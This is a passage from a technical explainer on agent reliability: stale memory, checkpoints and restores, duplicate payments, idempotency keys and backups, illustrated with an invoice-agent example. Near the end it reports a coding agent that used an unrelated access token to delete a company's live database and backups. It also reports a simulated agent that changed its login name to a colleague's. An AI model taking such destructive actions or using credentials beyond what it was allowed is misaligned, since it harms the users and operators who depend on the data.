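One repair is to check saved entries for conflicts when a new fact arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, in which a language model compares each new session with related entries. The model then keeps each old entry, replaces it, marks it stale, or records that the current value is unknown. Later answers may rely only on active entries. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the overall score on STALE rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from state resolution and premise resistance. On requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem needs extra model calls for new sessions, and it can't detect a change that nobody has mentioned to the agent.

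Expiry dates are a crude way to handle unreported changes because they only limit how long an entry can survive. GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that memories expire after 28 days. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the limit applies to facts that go unused. Running an expiry date takes almost no resources, but the date doesn't depend on whether the fact is still true. If a supplier invoices every quarter, the invoice agent would lose the correct account number between invoices, yet it could keep using a number that went out of date yesterday for weeks. When an entry expires, the agent should check it with the supplier instead of deleting it, so that it still has the old number to compare.

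When one fact changes, other entries may fall with it. The agent may have saved a payment template that uses account A, and a plan for Friday's payments that uses the template. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link entries to the ones that depend on them, an idea that goes back to the "truth maintenance systems" of the 1970s. When new evidence replaces an entry, their system follows the links and gives each entry one of four states:

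- active: the agent may rely on it
- needs verification: it depends on something that has changed
- historical only: the agent keeps it for questions about the past
- superseded: newer evidence has replaced it

The old account number would be superseded, the template would need verification, and Friday's plan would be historical only. Keeping the old entries made a clear difference in the tests. A competing method that rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

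PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, against 90% for the best competing method. Most of that gain came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without it, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Switching off the links raised total errors from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The check added one model call per question. A more serious limit is that the benchmark supplied the links, and each of its 100 cases had only six memories. A working agent would have to identify the links itself, and if it missed one, the payment template would stay active with an outdated account number.

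The simplest repair is ordinary code that always uses the newest matching entry. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, had a model list the entries that matched a question, and code then picked the one with the highest version number. This scored 78.0%, compared with 67.2% when the model read the retrieved entries and answered in one step. Most of the improvement came from listing the candidates before choosing, because a model choosing from such a list scored 76.0%, only 2 points less than the code. On 45 questions from long chats, with dates in place of version numbers, the method using code got 26 right and the one-step approach 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

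The rule is still useful because it takes little computation, people can inspect it, and it treats every case alike. However, it also repeats its mistakes. If the agent saves account A again in July, a rule that picks the latest recording date will always choose A over B.

Saved reports can conflict even when neither is an update of the other. *MoM* (2026) tested pairs of reports that placed one object in two locations, with nothing to show which was right. A store that keeps only the last report is right half the time, by chance. A store that kept both reports without choosing between them answered 97.9% of questions correctly once later evidence arrived. Until then, the agent should ask someone, but *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) identifies seeking clarification as the main weakness of current models.

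### When to act on a memory and when to check it

None of these repairs can reveal a change that has left no trace in the store. To find one, the agent has to check the source, as Copilot does each time it uses a memory. It opens the lines of code cited in the memory and saves a correction if the code contradicts the memory. GitHub reports that agents consistently caught false memories that its engineers had planted, but gives no counts. No test could support the company's later claim that stale context is "never used".

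This works for code because the cited line changes when the fact does. The March invoice never changes, so opening it again would confirm that the agent copied the number correctly but not that the number is still correct. The invoice agent needs a source that stays current, such as a person at the supplier, reached through the phone number in the contract.

Whether a saved fact is worth checking depends on how likely it is to have changed, how much would be lost if it has, and how much the check costs. If a phone call takes $5 of staff time and a $4,200 payment sent to the wrong account would be lost entirely, the call is worth making once the chance of a wrong account exceeds about 0.12%. Few companies could put the risk below that for an account number they last confirmed six months ago.

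The agent can act directly on a memory when an error would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For example, if it remembers that a supplier tends to send invoices twice, but the supplier has stopped, it only wastes a moment looking for a duplicate. It should check the source before it moves money, sends something it can't retract or relies on an approval. Unless the action is easy to undo, it should also check when two entries conflict or the request assumes the stored fact, even if the stakes seem minor.

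After checking a fact, the agent should save the result with the date and method, such as "confirmed by phone on 9 October", as it would in a handover note.

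## Checkpoints: saving a task in progress and resuming it

A handover note can explain why the work matters, but it misses whatever the agent did between writing the note and crashing. Checkpoints narrow that gap because the harness automatically saves the task's state at set points, in a form the agent can resume from. In Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a developer can request a checkpoint every three turns. If the test crashes, a retry restores the latest completed checkpoint.

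A checkpoint covers only some parts of an agent. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues sort the 12 systems they found into three kinds by recovery boundary, meaning what each restores: the harness's records, the workspace files, or the machine the agent works on. Most of the evidence on how well these systems work comes from 2026 papers that test coding and command-line tasks.

### What each kind of checkpoint restores

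LangGraph and CrewAI save the harness's records. LangGraph treats a job as a graph of steps, such as model calls and tool calls. After each round of steps, it saves a checkpoint containing the conversation, the intermediate results and the steps due next. The developer can resume from the latest checkpoint or an earlier one. LangGraph keeps the results recorded up to that point and reruns every later step, including model and tool calls. If the invoice agent crashes just after LangGraph saves the manager's approval, the agent resumes at the payment step.

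CrewAI, a framework in which several agents divide up a job, saves a checkpoint by default each time a task finishes. The checkpoint holds the agents' progress, outputs and memory, and a resumed run doesn't repeat finished tasks. If a task takes an hour, a crash near the end loses most of that hour's work, unless the developer has set CrewAI to save more often. Neither framework's checkpoint includes the workspace.

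Cline, Hermes, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI save workspace files. Their checkpoints generally leave out running programs and anything outside the project folder. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, copies the project's files to a separate git repository after each file change or terminal command. The user can then restore the files, the task history (which includes the conversation) or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves files just before it changes them or runs a command it recognises as destructive, but only if the user has switched checkpoints on. Restoring a Hermes checkpoint brings back the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps 20 checkpoints per project.

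E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, saves the whole sandbox. When the developer's code requests a snapshot, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox and copies its files and memory, including any running programs. Restoring the snapshot creates a new sandbox in which those programs continue from where they were. E2B takes snapshots only on request, so a crash loses everything since the last one.

### What a restored agent is made of

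Wu and colleagues describe all of these with one model. An agent has several components, such as its conversation, workspace and memory store, and each changes at its own pace. Let K be the set of components that a checkpoint covers. After a restore:

> restored system = (components in K, as saved) + (all other components, in whatever state they are found) + (the outside world, as it is now)

K is the recovery boundary. After recovery, a component outside K may hold newer data because it kept running, may have restarted empty, or may have been restored from a different copy.

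Suppose LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the invoice agent at 14:00 and the server fails at 14:31. After the restore, the conversation and task list date from 14:00. The company's software rebuilds the workspace from that morning's copy, and the bank's records include payments made up to 14:31. This combination of states never existed while the agent was working.

Restored components can come from different moments, as long as they could have existed together. Computer scientists call such a combination a consistent cut. If a saved component reflects an event, the saved components must also reflect any earlier events among them that led to it. The idea goes back to a 1985 paper on distributed snapshots by K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport.

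Take two components, the agent's conversation and a payment file that it will later send to the bank. Three things happen in order:

1. In the conversation, the agent decides to add invoice 216 to the file.
2. The file gains a line for 216.
3. The agent rereads the file and notes in the conversation that 216 is included.

If the restore combines the conversation from just before step 3 with the file from any time after step 2, the cut is consistent. The agent rereads the file and carries on.

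Suppose the conversation comes from after step 3 and the file from before step 2. Based on the conversation, the agent assumes the file includes 216, so it sends the file without that line and the supplier goes unpaid. If instead the conversation comes from before step 1 and the file from after step 2, the agent adds a second line for 216 and the supplier is paid twice.

### Four ways a faithful restore can go wrong

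Wu and colleagues tested how often restores cause problems, using 347 benchmark tasks. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 106 from AgentBench, which covers operating systems, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task with the model DeepSeek-v4 under LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for 1,735 runs in total. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own restore function and compared the result with the original run. They looked for four kinds of failure, apart from external effects that survive the rollback.

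In 67.2% of runs, the checkpoint left out something the agent needed. For example, an agent checks the settings file for a software release, and the harness records that it passed but doesn't save the file, which is in a temporary workspace. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent releases an unchecked file. Recording the file's version number, as a good handover note does, would reveal that the file is not the one the agent checked.

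In 28.2% of runs, the checkpoint held the relevant parts, but the restore combined versions of them that had never coexisted. All of these cases occurred in Hermes and Cline, which can return files and conversation to different points. For example, a coding agent might fix a security flaw and pass the tests. If something else then breaks, the developer might restore the previous day's files but keep the conversation to avoid explaining the job again. This removes the fix but keeps the record of the passed tests, so the agent may submit the flawed code without testing it again.

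In 11.4% of runs, the outside world had changed since the checkpoint. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. The list is restored exactly as it was saved, so the agent sends the next document to a former employee. An approval that has expired since the checkpoint causes the same problem.

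Vague wording makes this more likely. The saved states contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the invoice agent saves "pay everything due today" on Monday and resumes on Wednesday, it will pay a different set of invoices. Saving a fixed date, as in "pay everything due on 5 October", avoids this problem.

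A restore usually repeats the steps after the checkpoint, and a language model can give different answers to the same text. In 67.7% of runs, the model chose differently the second time. Suppose the invoice agent correctly decides that invoice 219 is a duplicate and puts it on hold, but the server crashes before the harness saves that decision. The restore works, but the agent considers the invoice again, wrongly decides it is genuine and pays it.

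Wu and colleagues found that runs diverged when the saved state left too many details unspecified, such as the order of the steps, the criteria for success or the machine's setup. Clear written instructions therefore also help after a restore. An explicit rule for spotting duplicates would make the agent more likely to hold 219 again.

### What the failure rates measure

The study counts a failure when a restore breaks a link that could affect the task's outcome, whether or not the task then goes wrong, so these rates don't measure how often restores caused harm. For the last kind, the researchers repeated the steps after the checkpoint three times and counted a failure if any repeat took a meaningfully different path, even though the new path might be just as good as the old one.

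A language model reconstructed the events in each run and marked which differences mattered. The researchers then checked every case by hand and confirmed 98.7% of the reported failures. They also picked 30 of the confirmed failures and showed that an attacker could exploit all of them.

The table gives the share of each framework's 347 runs with each failure, calculated from the study's counts.

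| Framework | Something left out | Parts that never coexisted | Outside world changed | Model chose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% |

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking because the frameworks save at different moments. CrewAI's checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date. That explains its zero in the third column, but also means the agent has more work to repeat. E2B has no checkpoint schedule of its own, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call, which a customer might not do. The results also depend on the tasks, most of which involved local files and simulated environments. An agent that deals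 with suppliers and banks depends much more on things outside its own machine.

E2B's zeros in the first two columns do reflect its design, because it saves files and memory together, but they apply only to what is inside the sandbox. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps its session log outside the sandbox, so a snapshot of the sandbox alone could still leave the log and the files inconsistent with each other.

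### The cost of saving more

One way to avoid the mismatches that partial checkpoints cause is to save everything after every turn. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and overhead of this approach in *Crab*. They took Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent could already solve, crashed each run once at a random point and replayed the model's recorded responses after the restore. When they restored only the conversation, 8–13% of tasks ended correctly. Restoring files as well raised this to 28–42%, and also restoring running programs raised it to 100%.

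Terminal-Bench is a demanding test because it checks the state of the whole machine at the end, including running programs. The invoice agent, which mostly reads documents and fills in a file, would probably lose less from a checkpoint that leaves out running programs.

In an earlier test on 50 tasks, the researchers also used a live model to see whether an agent could repair the damage itself. With only the conversation restored, the live model succeeded on 28% of tasks, compared with 6% under replay. With the files restored too, it succeeded on 34%, compared with 48% under replay, because agents that noticed something missing sometimes made changes that took them further off course. A capable model therefore can't reliably make up for an incomplete checkpoint.

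Saving everything slows tasks down when many agents share a machine. With 96 sandboxes on one server, a full checkpoint after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Most of the delay comes from copying the memory of running programs. File snapshots took no more than about 22 milliseconds, but saving 64 programs at once, each with a gigabyte of memory, took 47 seconds.

Most of those checkpoints are unnecessary, since over 75% of turns, often just file reads, change nothing that a restore would need. The harness can't reliably identify which turns matter from the commands alone, because a command to run a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or deletes a folder. Crab therefore monitors what happens in the operating system. After each turn, it saves the files, the running programs, both or neither while the agent waits for the model's next response. If the response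 arrives first, Crab holds it until the save finishes. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crash and no checkpoints.

If the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't save it after every turn, so this approach can leave the files newer than the agent's memory. The restored agent would otherwise repeat work it had already done, like the invoice agent adding a second line for 216. To prevent this, Crab gives the agent the recorded responses from its log, without running the actions again, until the agent catches up with the files. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) points out that Crab is built on other software's save and restore functions and doesn't test what those functions guarantee.

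Crab reduces the number of saves, while Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) make each save smaller by storing only the changes. They found that a typical step in a coding task changed about 12% of the agent's working memory and 0.005% of its files. To save, their system, *DeltaBox*, freezes the current files and writes later edits to a new layer on top. To go back, it switches to an earlier set of layers and starts the agent from a frozen copy of its process. The agent continues only once both are in place, so its files and memory match.

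A DeltaBox checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds and runs while the agent waits for the model. A rollback takes about 2 milliseconds. On the researchers' own server, E2B took about 1,070 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. The difference matters for agents that try many approaches and back out of the bad ones. In the researchers' tests, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of E2B's running time, while DeltaBox added 1–2%. A one-second pause would matter little for an invoice agent that saves once per invoice.

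DeltaBox keeps the frozen copies in memory, where they disappear if the machine crashes, so it also writes a copy to disk in the background. It does not recover the operating system's core or any files outside the task's own folder. *Planarian* (2026) describes a newer system that also saves files and running programs together, covering those inside a container.

### Going back after a mistake

After a crash, the agent usually needs to carry on with the same plan. But if the plan caused the failure, a restored agent is likely to follow it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model classified the runs, so these numbers are approximate.

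The same study found that errors typically entered early, about 18% of the way through a run, and became visible much later. By then the latest checkpoint would usually contain the error, so the agent has to resume from one saved before the error and do something different.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does both:

1. Before each model call, AgentRewind saves the conversation and the workspace files as a matched pair.
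2. When the agent gets stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what it did next.
3. The agent picks one and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. AgentRewind restores the conversation and files to that point, adds the note to the conversation and lets the agent continue.

The conversation up to the chosen point comes from a log, so AgentRewind doesn't repeat the earlier tool calls.

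The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks they had adapted from existing benchmarks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. When an agent submitted its work, a checker reported only the first requirement the agent had missed. A run failed after five submissions in a row that missed the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, agents that simply kept going completed 62.2% of tasks, agents that started again from scratch with notes on their past failures completed 78.0%, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the corresponding rates were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, although the gap between the last two could be due to chance.

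Going back partway can work better than continuing or restarting, as one task shows. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomy files and then build a catalogue, without altering six deliberately broken test files. In two of the attempts, it repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a setting that overwrote those files. The agent that kept going tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their contents. The one that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times in various ways. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before it built the catalogue, and kept both the repairs and a note about the setting. It then met every requirement.

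To see which parts of the system mattered, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time, apparently with one run of each reduced version:

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Go back with conversation, files and note | 87.8% |
| Go back, but keep the current conversation | 65.9% |
| Keep going, with no way back | 62.2% |
| Go back without a note | 51.2% |
| Go back, but keep the current files | 43.9% |

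Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than not going back at all. It leaves an inconsistent cut, in which the files contain changes the agent no longer remembers making. Wu and colleagues reported how often mismatches occur, and this result shows that this kind can stop an agent from finishing its work. Going back without a note also did worse than carrying on, probably because the agent tended to repeat the approach that had just failed.

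In a separate test, the researchers gave each of 50 failed runs two more chances from the same point. Agents with AgentRewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for agents that could only keep going. The benefit was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an outside benchmark, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89.

All of these tests had a checker that flagged the agent's mistakes, and most agents don't have one. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The invoice agent gets no error message when it pays a forged invoice, so it would have no reason to go back.

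AgentRewind doesn't restore running programs. If the workspace is a git repository, it restores the files but not the git history. A coding agent that starts each session by reading the git log, as in Anthropic's design, would then find entries for work that is no longer in the files.

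## External effects: why a restored agent may act twice

If the invoice agent pays a supplier and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint, the supplier keeps the money but the agent loses its record of having sent it.

Suppose the manager has approved invoice 222, for $500.

1. At 14:00 the harness saves a checkpoint in which invoice 222 is approved but not yet paid.
2. At 14:01 the agent instructs the bank to pay the supplier $500.
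3. The bank accepts the instruction and moves the money.
4. The agent's server crashes before the harness saves the bank's confirmation.
5. At 14:05 a new server restores the 14:00 checkpoint.
6. The agent finds an approved, unpaid invoice and pays it.

The supplier now has $1,000. The restore worked perfectly, and the bank's records show two ordinary payments, so the company may not notice the duplicate until someone compares the payments with the invoices.

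In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues reproduced this failure in LangGraph. One step of their workflow sent the payment and then fetched a receipt from a remote service. An attacker who controlled the receipt service returned an error after the payment went through. The step failed, so LangGraph saved no new checkpoint. It resumed from the one that held the approval, and the payment service paid again. Making the payment a separate step would have stopped this attack, because LangGraph would have saved the payment before the agent requested the receipt. But a crash between the payment and the save would still have caused a duplicate payment.

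A restored agent can also lose track of what it did before the failure. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent requests a new login key for a cloud service and crashes before recording it. After the restore, it requests another key and manages only that one, so the first key still works and nobody knows to revoke it.

Bug reports suggest that repeated actions are common. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks it surveyed, including emails that CrewAI sent twice. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The reports don't show how often the faults occur.

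### The output commit problem

Engineers studied this problem decades before AI agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which can't take back the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, even if something fails later. This is called the output commit problem, and the survey credits it to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini.

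The invoice agent broke that rule at 14:01. It paid when the harness had saved neither the model's decision to pay nor the payment details, both of which were part of the state the payment depended on.

One way to follow the rule is to save a full checkpoint before every output, which delays the output. The other is to log each event that the program couldn't reproduce by itself, such as an incoming message. After a crash, the system restores the last checkpoint and replays the logged events in their original order. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent on Strom and Yemini's technique, describes a system that works this way and holds back output until it has logged everything the output depends on. If a restarted program sends a message again, the system detects the duplicate by its message number and deletes it.

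Replay of this kind works only if a program always responds to the same events in the same way, and language models don't. Zheng and colleagues point out that even with a model's randomness set to zero, small rounding differences in the chips that run it can change its output. Recovery that relies on checkpoints alone isn't designed to reproduce the original run, and Elnozahy and colleagues considered it a poor fit for programs that often interact with the outside world. Yet LangGraph and CrewAI use a similar method to recover agents.

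An agent can still follow the rule if the harness treats each model reply as an event and saves it before acting on it. After a crash, the harness reuses the saved payment request instead of asking the model for a new one.

The harness still doesn't know whether the first request reached the bank. The bank keeps records that the agent can search, and it may be able to recognise a repeated request. Elnozahy and colleagues' model excludes this kind of help because it assumes that the outside world stores nothing and takes no part in recovery, which is true of a printer.

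### Why neither order is safe

Changing the order of the two steps does not avoid the problem. If the agent pays first and crashes before recording the payment, it pays again after it is restored. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the restored agent finds the record and moves on to the next invoice, and the supplier goes unpaid.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows, each with one lasting external action. They forced a failure between the action and the record in every run, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. The table shows how many workflows repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't.

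| External action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The rates are this high because every failure came at the worst possible moment. In the study's main test, which restored random checkpoints, only 40 of the 1,735 runs (2.3%) had an external effect that the restored agent had no record of. That figure is low mainly because most of the tasks were local, and few did anything that a restore would not undo. The invoice agent's risk is probably between the two figures, since it acts on the outside world all day but rarely crashes in the middle of a payment.

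The risk also depends on how often the harness saves. If it saves after every payment, an agent restored after a crash can repeat only the latest one. With CrewAI's default of one checkpoint per finished task, an agent that pays 20 invoices in one task and crashes near the end could pay nearly all of them again. Crashes may also be more likely around payments, because a slow or garbled reply from the bank can make the step fail.

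Besides "paid" and "unpaid", a payment record needs a third value, "started", to cover a payment that was under way when the server crashed. The harness saves this value just before it contacts the bank. The entry for invoice 215 in the good handover note served the same purpose. A restored agent that finds an invoice marked "started" has to check whether the payment went through before it pays.

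### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not. An idempotency key makes a request safe to repeat. It is a unique label that the server stores with the result of the first request. If the same label arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of sending another payment.

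AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, a guidance page for developers, recommends making every step idempotent before adding checkpoints, because a resumed agent may otherwise duplicate actions or corrupt data. For changes to stored data, it recommends conditional writes, which succeed only if the data is still in the expected state. For example, the agent's software could mark an invoice as "started" only if its status is still "unpaid".

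A key doesn't prevent a duplicate action if the model makes up a new key after the restore. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked reference numbers for duplicates. They restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before a transfer that had already gone through. In all 10 trials, the agent sent the transfer again with a new reference number and the bank accepted it. In 10 runs without a restore, the bank received no duplicates.

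With only 10 trials, the true rate of duplicates in this setup could be as low as about 70%. The test used one model and no real services, and it always restored the agent to a point where it could repeat the transfer. It shows that a bank's duplicate check can fail, but not how often agents in real use pay twice.

An ordinary program would also send a new reference number if it picked the number at random after the checkpoint. With a language model, the rest of the request may change too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a key calculated from the original request may not match the request the model writes on the second attempt. For example, a key based on the whole request would change if the payment description was "Invoice 222" the first time and "Inv. 222, office chairs" the second.

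The harness should therefore create the key in ordinary code and save it durably before it contacts the bank. Building the key from facts that don't change, as in "invoice-222-payment-1", is safer still, because the harness can then recreate the same key even if it loses the saved copy. The final number distinguishes between instalments on the same invoice.

This works only if the bank accepts keys and keeps them long enough. If the bank deletes keys after a day and the company restores the agent after a weekend, the second payment will go through. A key also prevents duplicates only within one service. If the restored agent pays by card instead of bank transfer, neither service will receive the same request twice.

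### Effect logs

When a service doesn't accept keys, the company can keep its own effect log, a list of the external actions its agent has taken. The harness adds an entry before each action and records the result afterwards. The log has to stay outside the recovery boundary, or restoring a checkpoint would erase entries the agent needs. When a restored agent tries to pay invoice 222, the harness finds the completed entry and returns the recorded confirmation without contacting the bank.

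To do this, the harness has to decide whether the new request repeats an old one. Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that would give this decision to a second language model that runs only after a restore. The second model would ignore details that vary by chance, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the requests matched, the agent would get the recorded reply. If they differed, ACRFence would block the action until the agent explicitly started a new branch of the work.

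Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so its accuracy is unknown. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. If a supplier sends two genuine invoices for $500 in the same week, the model might mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first, and the supplier would be paid only once. For invoices, ordinary code that compares invoice numbers would be cheaper and more reliable. A model makes more sense for actions that have no such number, like sending emails.

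An effect log requires nothing from the outside service, but it can't always show whether an action took effect. If the server crashes after the bank accepts a payment and before the harness logs the result, the entry stays at "started".

### Durable execution

Durable execution extends this record-keeping to the whole job. Temporal, one such system, saves the result of each step as it finishes. After a crash, it runs the job's code again from the beginning but supplies the saved results instead of repeating the steps. When it reaches a step with no saved result, it carries on normally. This is much like the log and replay in Strom and Yemini's work. AWS Step Functions, a related service, saves the state of a job each time it moves between steps and can restart it from the point of failure.

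Zheng and colleagues object that durable execution assumes a retried request will be identical to the original. The objection is weaker if the software saves each model reply as a separate step, because a retry after a crash then sends the same saved request. It still holds if someone rewinds the agent to a point before that reply. It also holds even without a crash if the bank is slow to answer, the harness reports an error to the model, and the model writes a new payment request.

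Durable execution can avoid repeating finished steps without help from the outside service. It normally retries a step that a crash interrupted, however, so the service, such as a bank, must either recognise the repeat or let the agent look up the first attempt. The developer must also write the job's code to take the same path whenever it gets the same results, so the code cannot, for example, check today's date without recording the result.

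### Asking the service what happened

The most direct way to find out whether a payment marked "started" went through is to look for it in the bank's records. The bank must let customers search by a reference they chose, and the harness must have saved that reference before sending the payment. Searching by amount and date is less reliable because another payment may match.

If the search finds the payment, the agent can record it and move on. If it finds nothing, the bank may not have listed the payment yet, or the first request may still be on its way. The agent should send the same request again with the same key. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent should wait and search again. If the result is still unclear, a person should decide whether to pay.

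With a saved key and a search, the crash at 14:01 would end differently:

1. The harness saves the model's payment request for invoice 222 with the key "invoice-222-payment-1" and marks it "started". It keeps this record outside the checkpoint.
2. It sends the request to the bank, and the server crashes before the confirmation arrives.
3. The new server restores the 14:00 checkpoint. Before the model runs, the harness searches the bank's records for every payment marked "started".
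4. It finds the $500 payment, marks the invoice as paid and adds the confirmation to the agent's conversation.

If the harness skipped the last part of step 4, the invoice would still appear to the model as approved and unpaid, and the model might try to pay it again. The bank would then have to catch the duplicate payment.

### Compensating actions

Once a duplicate payment has gone out, the company can only try to offset it. A compensating action is a new action, such as a refund, that counteracts an earlier one. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a recovery method based on compensating actions. A saga is a long job split into steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails permanently, the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. For example, an agent might reserve money in a budget, order a laptop and then try to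 book a courier. If no courier is available, the agent cancels the order and then releases the money.

An agent can only compensate for an action if the outside service offers a way to cancel or refund it, and the agent needs the order number or payment reference to do so. If it has lost its record of the action, it must first find the order or payment again. The agent may also repeat a refund request if it crashes after sending the first one, so refunds need idempotency keys too.

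Compensating for an action does not remove all its effects. After a duplicate payment is refunded, the bank's records still show both payments and the refund, and the company may have paid a fee or missed another bill while the money was gone. In a 2026 business survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 79% of respondents said they had reversed an agent's action. The survey's sponsor, Kore.ai, sells agent software, and the figure covers all agent mistakes, not only duplicates after a restore.

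### What to do after a crash

The right response depends on whether the agent can reverse the action, compensate for it, or do neither.

A reversible action is one that the agent can undo completely, such as changing the name on an account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simulated software company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague a question. The agent changed the name on its own login account to that colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Nobody changed the name back, and restoring the agent's own state would not have done so. After a crash, an agent that was changing a name should compare the current name with the intended one and correct it if necessary. To undo the change, it needs a record of the old name. It should also check that nobody else has changed the name since, because restoring the old name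 would erase that later change.

The $500 payment is a compensable action, since the supplier can return the money. After a crash, the agent should not pay again until it has searched the bank's records or can repeat the request with the original key. If it finds a duplicate, it should tell the manager and ask the supplier for a refund or a credit against the next invoice. Either remedy depends on the supplier's cooperation. If the agent paid a forged invoice, it should treat the payment as irreversible and alert the bank at once.

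An irreversible action, such as emailing a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, has no adequate remedy. The harness can hold such a message for a few minutes so that a person can stop it. After a crash, the agent should check the mailbox's sent folder and ask a person if it can't tell whether the message went out. If neither a key nor a search is available, recording the action before taking it is usually safer than acting first, because someone can send a missing email later but can't take back one sent to the wrong person. A fraud alert to the bank is an exception, and the agent should resend it if in doubt, because a second alert takes the bank a few minutes to handle, while a missing one could cost the company the whole payment.

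## Backups: separate copies for loss and corruption

A checkpoint lets an agent resume a task after its server crashes, but if the checkpoint is on the same disk as the work, a disk failure destroys both. A backup has to survive the loss of the original, so its location matters more than its format. The necessary distance between them depends on what the company might lose.

| Loss | Where a surviving copy must be |
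|---|---|
| A disk or server | On another machine |
| A memory store, through deletion or corruption | In a different store that also keeps older versions |
| A data centre or region | In another region |
| A provider account, through closure, theft or misuse | Under another account with its own login |

A copy of the invoice agent's memory in another region would survive a fire that destroyed the original. But if one account controls both the original and the copy, anyone who gets into that account can delete them both.

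### An agent that deleted the backups too

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database and its recent backups on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could delete anything in the account. The agent deleted the live database with a single request, which took nine seconds.

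The backups were deleted too because they belonged to the same volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

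Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps off-site "disaster backups". He doesn't say which copies Railway used for the recovery. For more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so he could not plan around those copies. Crane also says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

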